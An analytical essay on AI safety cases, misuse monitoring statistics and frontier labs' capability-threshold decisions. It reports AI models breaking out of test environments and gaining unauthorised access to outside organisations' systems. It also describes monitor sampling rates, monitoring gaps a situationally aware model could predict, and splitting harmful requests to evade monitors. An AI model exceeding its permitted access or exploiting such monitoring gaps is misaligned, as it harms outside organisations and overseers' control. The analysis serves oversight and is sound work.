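After release, the chatbot's users go from a few dozen testers to perhaps millions of people, some of whom will persistently try to misuse it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse, and describes attackers who continuously test its safeguards. Zimmermann (2026), in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, quotes the company as saying that no developer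 had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse to develop such weapons. Until then, outsiders therefore had very little evidence to check a company's claim that its filters were working.

Users also connect the chatbot to tools that the testers never tried. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that a model's behaviour depends so heavily on its instructions, tools and surrounding software that nobody can assess its safety apart from them. If a firm builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may also update the model without notice, leaving the firm with test results for a system it no longer runs.

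Safeguards can weaken while the model stays the same. Attackers share the tricks that work, and an engineer may turn off a filter for a test and forget to turn it back on. The testers may also have underestimated what the model can do. Someone may then discover a better way of prompting it months later, which would show that the safety case was already wrong at release.

### Safety performance indicators

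A *dynamic safety case* is a safety case that the company keeps revising while the system is in use. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a partly automated way to do this. Lee and colleagues describe the method as tying the claims in the safety case to live measurements called *safety performance indicators*.

A number on a dashboard can change for several reasons, so it is not yet an indicator in this sense. If the chatbot's filter blocks twice as many requests this month, there may be more attackers, the filter may have become stricter, or a popular biology course may have started. To get an indicator, the company has to start from a claim and ask what it could measure that would look different if the claim were false. It then sets a cut-off, decides who will take the measurement and how often, and commits to reopening the claim if the result passes the cut-off. As in Assurance 2.0,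 a reopened claim counts as unsupported until somebody has investigated it.

The table gives six indicators for the chatbot, with invented cut-offs.

| Subject | Indicator | Claim it bears on | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Average score over ten runs on the 100 laboratory problems, using the best public tools | The chatbot knows too little to guide a novice | More than 5 points above the score at release |
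| Ability | Real laboratory problems that users solve with the chatbot, of a kind it failed in tests | Real work is harder than the test | One confirmed case |
| Behaviour | Dangerous help that nobody asked for, in a sample of conversations | The chatbot does not volunteer dangerous help | One confirmed case |
| Behaviour | Difference in the rate of misbehaviour between tests and live traffic | Good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour with users | Two percentage points |
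| Safeguards | Misses among 299 new forbidden requests that testers send each month | The filter misses fewer than 1% of such requests | One miss |
| Safeguards | Planted requests that do not appear in the filter's log | The filter runs on all traffic | One missing entry |

Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, offer a safety case template for systems that keep changing. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support this, the developer shows that it controls how updates are made and reversed, that the new version does not score significantly worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and that its indicators are within bounds set in advance. The developer also records who approved the revised safety case.

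The comparison between versions is the weak part. Suppose an update doubles the share of forbidden requests that the filter misses, from 1% to 2%. If testers send 300 requests to each version, they can expect about three misses from the old one and six from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. So the developer would usually find no significant decline, even though the miss rate had doubled. Lee and colleagues use a better rule in another of their templates, which requires the developer to show that any difference from a baseline is smaller than a stated margin. That rule would suit updates too, as long as the developer also compares each version with the one it first released, so that small declines cannot add up unnoticed.

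There is little evidence yet on how well dynamic safety cases work. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated theirs on a template for cyber risks. Lee and colleagues worked through the example of a government system for scoring tenders, but they used a different template from the one for updates.

### What a sample can show

Reading every conversation is expensive, so companies often read a sample. Suppose the chatbot's monitor reads one request in 500, chosen at random, and recognises every harmful request that it reads. Attackers then carry out ten harmful episodes of one request each. The chance that the monitor sees any of them is

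1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁰ ≈ 2%.

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the number of harmful requests has to be about

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.998 ≈ 1,500.

One in 500 is a realistic rate. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of how it monitors internal use of its models. An automated monitor reads 25% of the traffic in which common coding agents might take an important action, and 5%, 0.2% (one in 500) or 0.02% of less risky kinds of traffic. The table applies the same arithmetic to each rate.

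| Share of requests read | Chance of seeing any of ten harmful requests | Harmful requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | About 15,000 |
| 0.2% | 2% | About 1,500 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 25% | 94% | 11 |

It therefore makes sense to read much more of the riskiest traffic, as Anthropic does. But the figures hold only if the monitor recognises every harmful request it reads. If the chatbot's monitor recognises only 60% of them, the number of requests it must read to detect a harm rate of one in 500 rises from 1,500 to about 2,500. Anthropic's monitoring has a second stage that removes false alarms, leaving staff to review about 50 cases a week by hand. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems.

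Longer episodes are easier to catch. If each of the ten attackers sends 50 harmful requests, the monitor will see at least one of the 500 about 63% of the time. An attacker can lower that probability by splitting the work into questions that each look innocent, so the monitor should read whole conversations where it can.

The calculation also holds only if every request is equally likely to be selected. If the company exempts some kind of traffic from monitoring, it has no chance of seeing harm there, however common that harm is. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal monitoring has gaps that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict. thezvi objects to leaving any such gap and suggests giving every output, however harmless it looks, a small chance of random review.

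If a monitor reads one in 500 requests, a single confirmed harmful request in the sample suggests about 500 in total, with a 95% interval from roughly 13 to 2,800. If the company waits for a second or third case before it reopens its safety claim, hundreds more could get through in the meantime.

However, finding nothing at that rate is very weak evidence that no misuse occurred. Suppose the company believes there is a 10% chance that someone is carrying out the ten short episodes. After a month in which the monitor sees nothing, that chance falls only to 9.8%. If the monitor had a 95% chance of seeing them, it would fall to about 0.6%. The company would write "we observed no misuse of this kind" in its public report in either case, and readers can't tell the two cases apart unless it also publishes the chance that it would have observed such misuse.

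*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sums up part of Anthropic's case that its models are not secretly misaligned as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". That argument can be sound, but only to the extent that someone has looked in the right place. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Before that review, Anthropic could truthfully have said it knew of no such intrusions.

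### Trials without a failure

A company doesn't have to wait for attackers in order to check a filter, because its own testers can send forbidden requests. If the filter misses a share p of them, the chance that it catches all of n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a filter that misses exactly 1%,

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%.

A filter that misses 1% of the requests it should catch has just over a 5% chance of catching 298 in a row. The company therefore needs 299 trials without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the filter misses fewer than 1%. A filter with a 1% miss rate would get through 100 trials without a failure 37% of the time, and that result supports only a claim that the miss rate is below about 3%. To claim a miss rate below 0.1%, the company needs nearly 3,000 trials without a failure.

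The rule in the table, which reopens the claim after one miss in 299 requests, would fail even a very good filter, one that misses only one request in a thousand, about one month in four. The company could instead send 473 requests and allow one miss. This gives the same protection against a filter that misses 1% of requests, and the very good filter would fail only about 8% of the time. The company has to choose between the two plans before it starts. If it sends 299 requests, sees a miss, and only then decides to continue to 473, the chance of passing a filter that misses 1% rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

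The requests also have to resemble what attackers will send next month. Testing 299 rewordings of one request is closer to running one trial than 299. Attackers also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, someone who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The claim about the filter therefore needs to be paired with a claim that the company will notice and stop people who try repeatedly.

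### Eleven months without the filters

None of these calculations helps if the filter is not running. Anthropic releases models with blocking *classifiers*, programs that check conversations and stop those that could help someone build a biological weapon. Its *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, discloses that from May 2025, when it began releasing models with these classifiers, until April 2026, they did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and judge the answers.

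The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day. Most could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate fixed answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even someone seeking a known type of weapon.

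The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no record of a suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. Somebody would have had to go back to the raw transcripts to find such a conversation.

Anthropic eventually did that. It had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message a person had sent during the period, and Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to get forbidden answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

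Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It expects sustained help to matter more to an attacker than a single exchange. thezvi agrees that sustained help probably matters more, but points out that an attacker may be stuck on one problem that a single exchange could solve.

The review is much better evidence than an assurance that nobody had noticed anything. Its weakest part is the red-teaming. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378 and found nothing concerning, up to 34 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. Reading the rest might not have revealed an attacker either. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers are paid to ask for forbidden material, so the attacker's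 transcripts would look like ordinary work.

The result also depends on how often Sonnet 5 overlooks a harmful conversation. Anthropic could measure this by hiding known harmful transcripts among the real ones. If it hid 299, Sonnet 5 would have to find all of them to support a claim that it misses fewer than 1%.

Anthropic then corrected its first Risk Report, from February 2026, changing its estimate of the risk from its models in this area from "very low" to "low". The gap was already open in February, and the company now admits that it had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. The August report also raises its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a change that ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) treats separately. Anthropic attributes this second increase to uncertainty after the incidents in cyber tests.

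The biology correction was right even though the review found no clear misuse. When Anthropic made the February estimate, contractors could use its models without the classifiers, and the company thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other similar gaps exist. The size of the correction is hard to judge because, as thezvi observes, "very low" and "low" have no strict definitions. An outside reviewer who had only the February report could not have found the gap, since the report left out the platforms. Later reviewers have worked under similar limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section of the August report using only Anthropic's own text.

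### What would have caught the gap

The simplest answer is a planted test request. Every day, on every route by which people reach the model, a program sends a harmless message that the classifier is certain to flag. The company writes down beforehand that the flag must appear in the log within an hour, and that a missing entry means the safeguard has failed on that route. On the feedback platforms, the first such message would have gone through without a block or a log entry, and the company would have known about the failure within a day. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report (2026)*, a post on a personal blog, recommends such tests and also recommends making sure that the setting that turns off blocking cannot affect the logs.

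But Anthropic had not thought of the feedback platforms as a risk, so it might have left them off the list of routes to test. A second check, which doesn't need such a list, is to compare the number of requests the model's servers answer with the number the classifiers check. If the company did this daily, it would be unlikely to miss an unexplained difference of 400,000.

The empty log could also have raised suspicion. The feedback platforms were used for red-teaming, in which people deliberately write forbidden requests, and the later review flagged an average of more than a hundred transcripts a month. A working classifier would have recorded alarms regularly. Companies rarely treat a low count as a warning, because it looks like good news on most dashboards. If the company had set a minimum number of alarms for each platform as well as a maximum, a month with none would have triggered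 an investigation.

Two other failures in the August report lasted because nobody had set up checks that would catch them. In the first, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among Anthropic's most capable, and it was exposed for about two weeks without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. In the second, filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of the training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models. According to the passage that thezvi quotes, staff found this while investigating a recent model's odd behaviour. Planting a few documents that the filters should have removed would have exposed the fault before training began.

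Planted requests show that a filter is on, but they reveal little about how well it works, so the company still needs the 299 varied ones. There are also good reasons to let some traffic bypass the filters, such as research on the filters themselves. The company can list each exemption with the name of the person responsible, the expected number of requests and an expiry date, and treat any other unfiltered traffic as a failure. Anthropic's internal setting would then have been on the list with a limit suited to a small internal test, and traffic from 50,000 outside contractors would have exceeded that limit almost at once.

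## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Test scores and monitoring data rarely settle by themselves whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so someone has to compare them with the threshold's wording and decide. Anthropic has had to do this with unclear evidence for two thresholds, one on biological weapons and one on AI research. In 2025 it acted as if a model had crossed the biological weapons threshold because it could not show that it hadn't. In August 2026 it reported that it had not reached the AI research threshold, although one figure in its unpublished evidence was within 2% of it.

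### What a judge has to settle

For outsiders to be able to check the verdict, the judge has to answer five questions, preferably in this order.

1. Which wording applies? Companies revise their thresholds, so the judge needs the version in force on the date the evidence covers. The judge also has to know whether the wording is about a single model or about the company's progress as a whole.
2. What evidence did the company name beforehand? If it named a test and a cut-off, the judge can read off the result. If it did not, the judge has to decide what counts as evidence after seeing it.
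3. Who bears the burden of proof? Either somebody has to show that the model is over the line, or the company has to show that it is not.
4. What does an unclear result trigger?
5. Who decides, and who else can see the evidence?

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is unclear, as the table shows.

| Evidence | Rule that acts when danger is shown | Rule that acts when safety cannot be shown |
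|---|---|---|
| The model is clearly below the threshold | No action | No action |
| The evidence is unclear | No action | Stronger safeguards |
| The model is clearly above the threshold | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards |

Which rule is better depends on what the safeguards cost. Suppose stronger filters for the imagined chatbot would cost $20 million, and would prevent $10 billion of damage on average if the chatbot really can guide a novice. They are worth having if the chance that it can is above

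$20 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.2%.

At that price, the company should act on a slight suspicion. If the only effective response were a long pause that cost $5 billion, the same calculation would give a threshold of 50%, and the company could reasonably wait until danger was more likely than not.

The rule also affects how hard a company looks for danger. If the rule requires proof of danger, a company with poor tests is free to release its model. If the company must instead show that the model is safe, it has a reason to pay for good tests, because they may spare it unnecessary safeguards. But it can also satisfy this rule dishonestly by testing half-heartedly. And once its tests are saturated, every new model counts as having crossed the threshold.

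### Biological weapons

Anthropic's first policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was mainly for models that might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. The new safeguards included the classifiers that Anthropic later discovered were not running on its contractors' platforms.

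OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other software. It classified the product as High for biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

By February 2026 the uncertainty had become lasting, and Anthropic called it a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company had also supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

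The precautionary rule worked here because the response was affordable. Anthropic reports that it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and that having to comply pushed it to build better classifiers. It doubts that the same would be true at higher levels, and cites a RAND report that concludes that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Acting on suspicion is generally difficult for this reason. The most dangerous abilities need the most expensive safeguards, so companies will want the most proof before paying for them, even though waiting is riskiest in those cases.

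Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its case was weak because it was uncertain itself. A company can take precautions against a danger that is only possible, but others it asks to do the same will want to know how likely the danger is. "We could not rule it out" covers anything from a 2% chance to a 90% chance. If the company published its estimate with the verdict, readers could decide for themselves whether the chance was high enough to act on.

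### The staff survey and the February verdict

The two parts of Anthropic's AI research threshold need different evidence. For the first part, Anthropic can test each model separately to see whether it can replace the company's research staff. Testing a single model can't settle the second part, whether the speed of AI progress has doubled, because that depends on a whole series of models.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, partly based on a survey of staff who used its models. METR reviewed that part of the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and it was poorly framed. METR also cited its own research on how badly people judge how AI affects their productivity, including a trial in which developers thought AI had sped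 them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which treated missing data as evidence of safety. Its argument considered only full automation, although AI could greatly speed up research before then.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It also relied on later evidence, including its own tests and the fact that no one had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its report gave readers in February little reason to believe it.

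Staff surveys have also produced figures that look alarming. An earlier Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and safety, gave a median self-reported productivity gain of twofold for the heaviest users and a mean above threefold. A critic quoted in *wunan's shortform* complained that the company offered very little evidence ruling out a dramatic acceleration, but also suspected that the gains were inflated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a later fourfold figure. Taken literally, that figure would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely.

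If a company dismisses high answers as inflated and low answers as the product of a bad survey, it can't use surveys to support a verdict in either direction. A company that wants to use a survey should say in advance which answers would change its mind.

Even accurate answers would need converting into a pace of progress, because doubling a researcher's output does not double that pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that overall progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the algorithms. In Anthropic's example, where each of the two improves threefold in a normal year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of ninefold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which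 is three normal years' work in one.

Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. Cotra assumes for simplicity that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it then takes nine times as much labour. With these assumptions and Anthropic's example,

overall pace = (1 + √L) ÷ 2,

where L is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour. If L is 2, the overall pace rises by only about 20%. If L is 4, it rises by 50%, and it doubles when L reaches 9. Cotra's own range for the labour needed to double the pace at first is four to nine times. She puts the present requirement at perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. The model is crude, but it gives a survey designer something to aim at. A twofold gain in productivity, even if real, would be a long way from the threshold.

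### The unclear results of summer 2026

METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5 in June gave a result that was unclear in a different way. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks, but judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue, and its results fitted the existing trend. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

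That is a reasonable way to report an unclear result, since it gives a judgement, the grounds for it and what is missing. But it covers only the first part of the threshold, and the second part was in doubt.

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, covered the period up to 15 July. For the first part, the company had something close to a numerical threshold. Its CoBench test uses problems that its staff had already solved and measures how often a model can find the root cause. thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. The company thought a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. Only Anthropic can run the test, and it chose the problems, but it would find a future score of 86% hard to dismiss.

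The second part had no such number. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE quotes it as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in the unpublished version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

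METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was true, but a reader of the public report could have taken it for a clear no, when nobody could measure the pace of AI progress accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

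METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, though it did not think this was more likely than not. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it.

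The evidence in August was unclear, and the assessors leaned towards the view that the threshold for AI research had not yet been crossed. Anthropic reported that it had not been. If Anthropic had treated AI research as it treated biology in 2025, it would have acted as though the threshold had been crossed.

Anthropic's defence is that the threshold is only a potential early warning. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic explains that the danger that matters most for its decisions is a runaway in which AI research compounds and brings an effective scale-up of 10³ to 10¹⁰ times within a year. On this view, a doubled pace is not yet the catastrophe. METR's agreement that the risk was low supports this view.

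But an early warning needs a lower standard of proof than the danger itself, because its whole value lies in coming early. The margin may also be small. If the scale-up is measured in the same way as the ninefold gain in Anthropic's example of a normal year, the lower end of the runaway requires a pace of

log 1,000 ÷ log 9 ≈ 3.1

times normal, against the threshold's 2. The upper end would take about 10.5 times normal. A company that can't tell whether its pace is 1.5 or 2.5 times normal has little room for error before 3.1.

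### METR's estimate for October

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the larger investigation that included METR's review. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

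The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one line to the scores from before October 2025 and another to the scores from after it, then compared the slopes. The estimates depend heavily on how the analysis is done.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
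| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | About 1.9 times, interval 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same data with other assumptions about how task difficulty is spread | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The analysis with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

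The interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the alternatives in the third row fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone could support almost any verdict. METR also relied on other evidence, much of which is not public.

Unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the trend hadn't changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a later post on the thezvi blog, thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. Mowshowitz also shows that estimates of the speed-up have risen. Anthropic had estimated it at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and at about 1.7 times in its card for a Haiku model.

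A doubling on METR's measure is still not quite a doubling under Anthropic's policy, which compares the current pace with both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. METR's comparison period included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than METR's baseline, METR's factor of 2 would be about 1.7 under the policy.

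The cause of the increase also matters. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That would fail a test that required AI to double the pace by itself, but the policy requires only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.

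Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She had not worked on the investigation or seen the unredacted report. The weakest point in her argument is the baseline, because METR did not set out to measure progress against Anthropic's fastest earlier period. But the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects but has not yet seen. That condition was much easier to meet, because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

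### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. In the amended version, Anthropic also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

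On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. The company wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The next day Anthropic announced in a new version of the prospectus that the company had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall pace of progress and on the abilities it expected future models to have, and not on observations of its current models.

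Zinner points out that both documents can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. That is correct, but it shows a weakness in reporting on this threshold model by model. Pace is a property of a series of models, so if Anthropic always asks whether the latest model has crossed the threshold, it can truthfully answer no at every release even as the pace increases.

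The policy allows a verdict based on forecasts because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling for the second part to apply. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research in January. The first model to benefit may be ready in June, and staff need several more models before they can tell a faster trend from luck. By the time they can confirm the doubling, it may be a year old. Anthropic admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards, which is good evidence that a rule limited to observed progress would take effect too late.

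The drawback is that an expectation is harder to prove wrong. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. If progress slowed in 2027, the company could say that the doubling was still to come. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it expects a doubling. It could have expected one in August, when it already thought one plausible, and nothing in the public record explains why its forecast had changed by November.

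Part of the explanation may be that the documents had different readers. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of a prospectus, so its lawyers have reason to disclose a threshold it may have met. There is no comparable penalty for leaving such a risk out of a system card. Anthropic has not said that this played any part.

### Redactions and outside review

Redactions make it hard for outsiders to check the determination of 10 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The material METR could not communicate included forecasts for future models, and the determination depends on such forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but readers had to rely on its judgement "much more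 than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. There is also a safety reason for the redactions, since a document that helped competitors speed up AI research would add to the danger the threshold concerns. Even the unredacted evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine them.

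Brinsa objects that Anthropic controlled the evidence, although METR drew its own conclusions, and that the public learned of the acceleration late. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but wants Congress to see the full report and supports a call to subpoena the company.

METR's other reviews in 2026 had different limits. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. For the October review of the section on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. In November, METR had far more access than in either of these reviews but published less of what it saw. It got more access than it had expected,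 but it did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

None of these arrangements gave METR a vote, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed its thresholds. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. thezvi thinks it should at least do so next time.

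A company could preregister its forecasts privately and still let others check them later. Anthropic could give METR a dated forecast of its AECI scores for the next twelve months and make it falsifiable by specifying what result would show that the expected doubling had not happened. A year later, METR could report how close the forecast came without publishing any technical detail.

### What the determination changed

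The determination had little immediate practical effect. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications", was still assessing the data and would report further. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The determination did not by itself stop any training or release, although Anthropic announced on 30 November a delay in training its next model.

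The policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold. These include carrying out ambitious security research and testing its models systematically for misalignment. Anthropic also wants to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats from people or AI systems, and calls this "eyes on everything". Its testers should become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The policy's more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

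When a verdict is based on expectation, the deadline for these measures is uncertain. If Anthropic reached the threshold on 10 November, it should have finished them by then, but thezvi read the August report as showing that it was not close to finishing. If the deadline falls only when the expected models arrive, Anthropic still has time, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

thezvi thinks this kind of flexibility is typical of how companies treat their thresholds. If a model technically crosses a line but doesn't seem dangerous, he expects the company to change the line or find a reason to ignore it. He also expects companies to act when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the line, and he thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions look good so far. He would still like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing should not count, because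 a company rushing to release a model will always be able to find a reason to discount it.

The November determination partly answers this criticism. Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold without waiting for conclusive data, even though it could have pointed to its latest model to argue otherwise. But it had not said in advance which forecast would lead to that conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell whether it followed a rule or made a new judgement.

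## When companies changed thresholds they had published

Anthropic had worded its AI research threshold five ways by November 2026, when it announced that it had met the threshold. Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold, since the early ones were partly guesses. But a threshold does not constrain a company that can change it whenever a model comes near it.

A revision *loosens* a policy if it lets the company build or release a more capable model with the same safeguards, or the same model with weaker ones. It *tightens* the policy if it does the opposite, and *clarifies* it if it wouldn't change any decision.

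Anthropic's record is the easiest to check because the company keeps old versions of its policy online and lists the changes in each new one. The list at the end of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes back to the first version, from September 2023. The table gives the main changes. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters.

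| Date and version | Old commitment | New commitment | How close a model was | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | Full tests every three months | Full tests every six months | Below every threshold, in Anthropic's judgement | Loosened |
| October 2024 (2.0) | ASL-3 safeguards for a model that can copy itself and survive unaided | More tests and faster preparation for such a model | As above | Loosened |
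| October 2024 (2.0) | No AI research threshold | A threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher or greatly speeding up AI progress | As above | Tightened |
| March 2025 (2.1) | One AI research threshold with two parts | Two thresholds, each with its own safeguards | No figure given | Clarified |
| March 2025 (2.1) | Define the next level's tests before building models at the present level | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Anthropic activated ASL-3 less than two months later | Loosened |
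| May 2025 (2.2) | Protect the weights from most insiders | Protect them from insiders who cannot get access to the systems that process them | Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later | Loosened |
| February 2026 (3.0) | Do not train or release a dangerous model unless safeguards make the risk acceptable | Promise a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors have strong safeguards | Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years | Loosened |
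| February 2026 (3.0) | A threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher | None | Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out | Loosened |
| April 2026 (3.1) | Compare AI progress with 2018 to 2024 | Compare it with the pace expected without much help from AI | Below, in Anthropic's judgement | Depends on the baseline |
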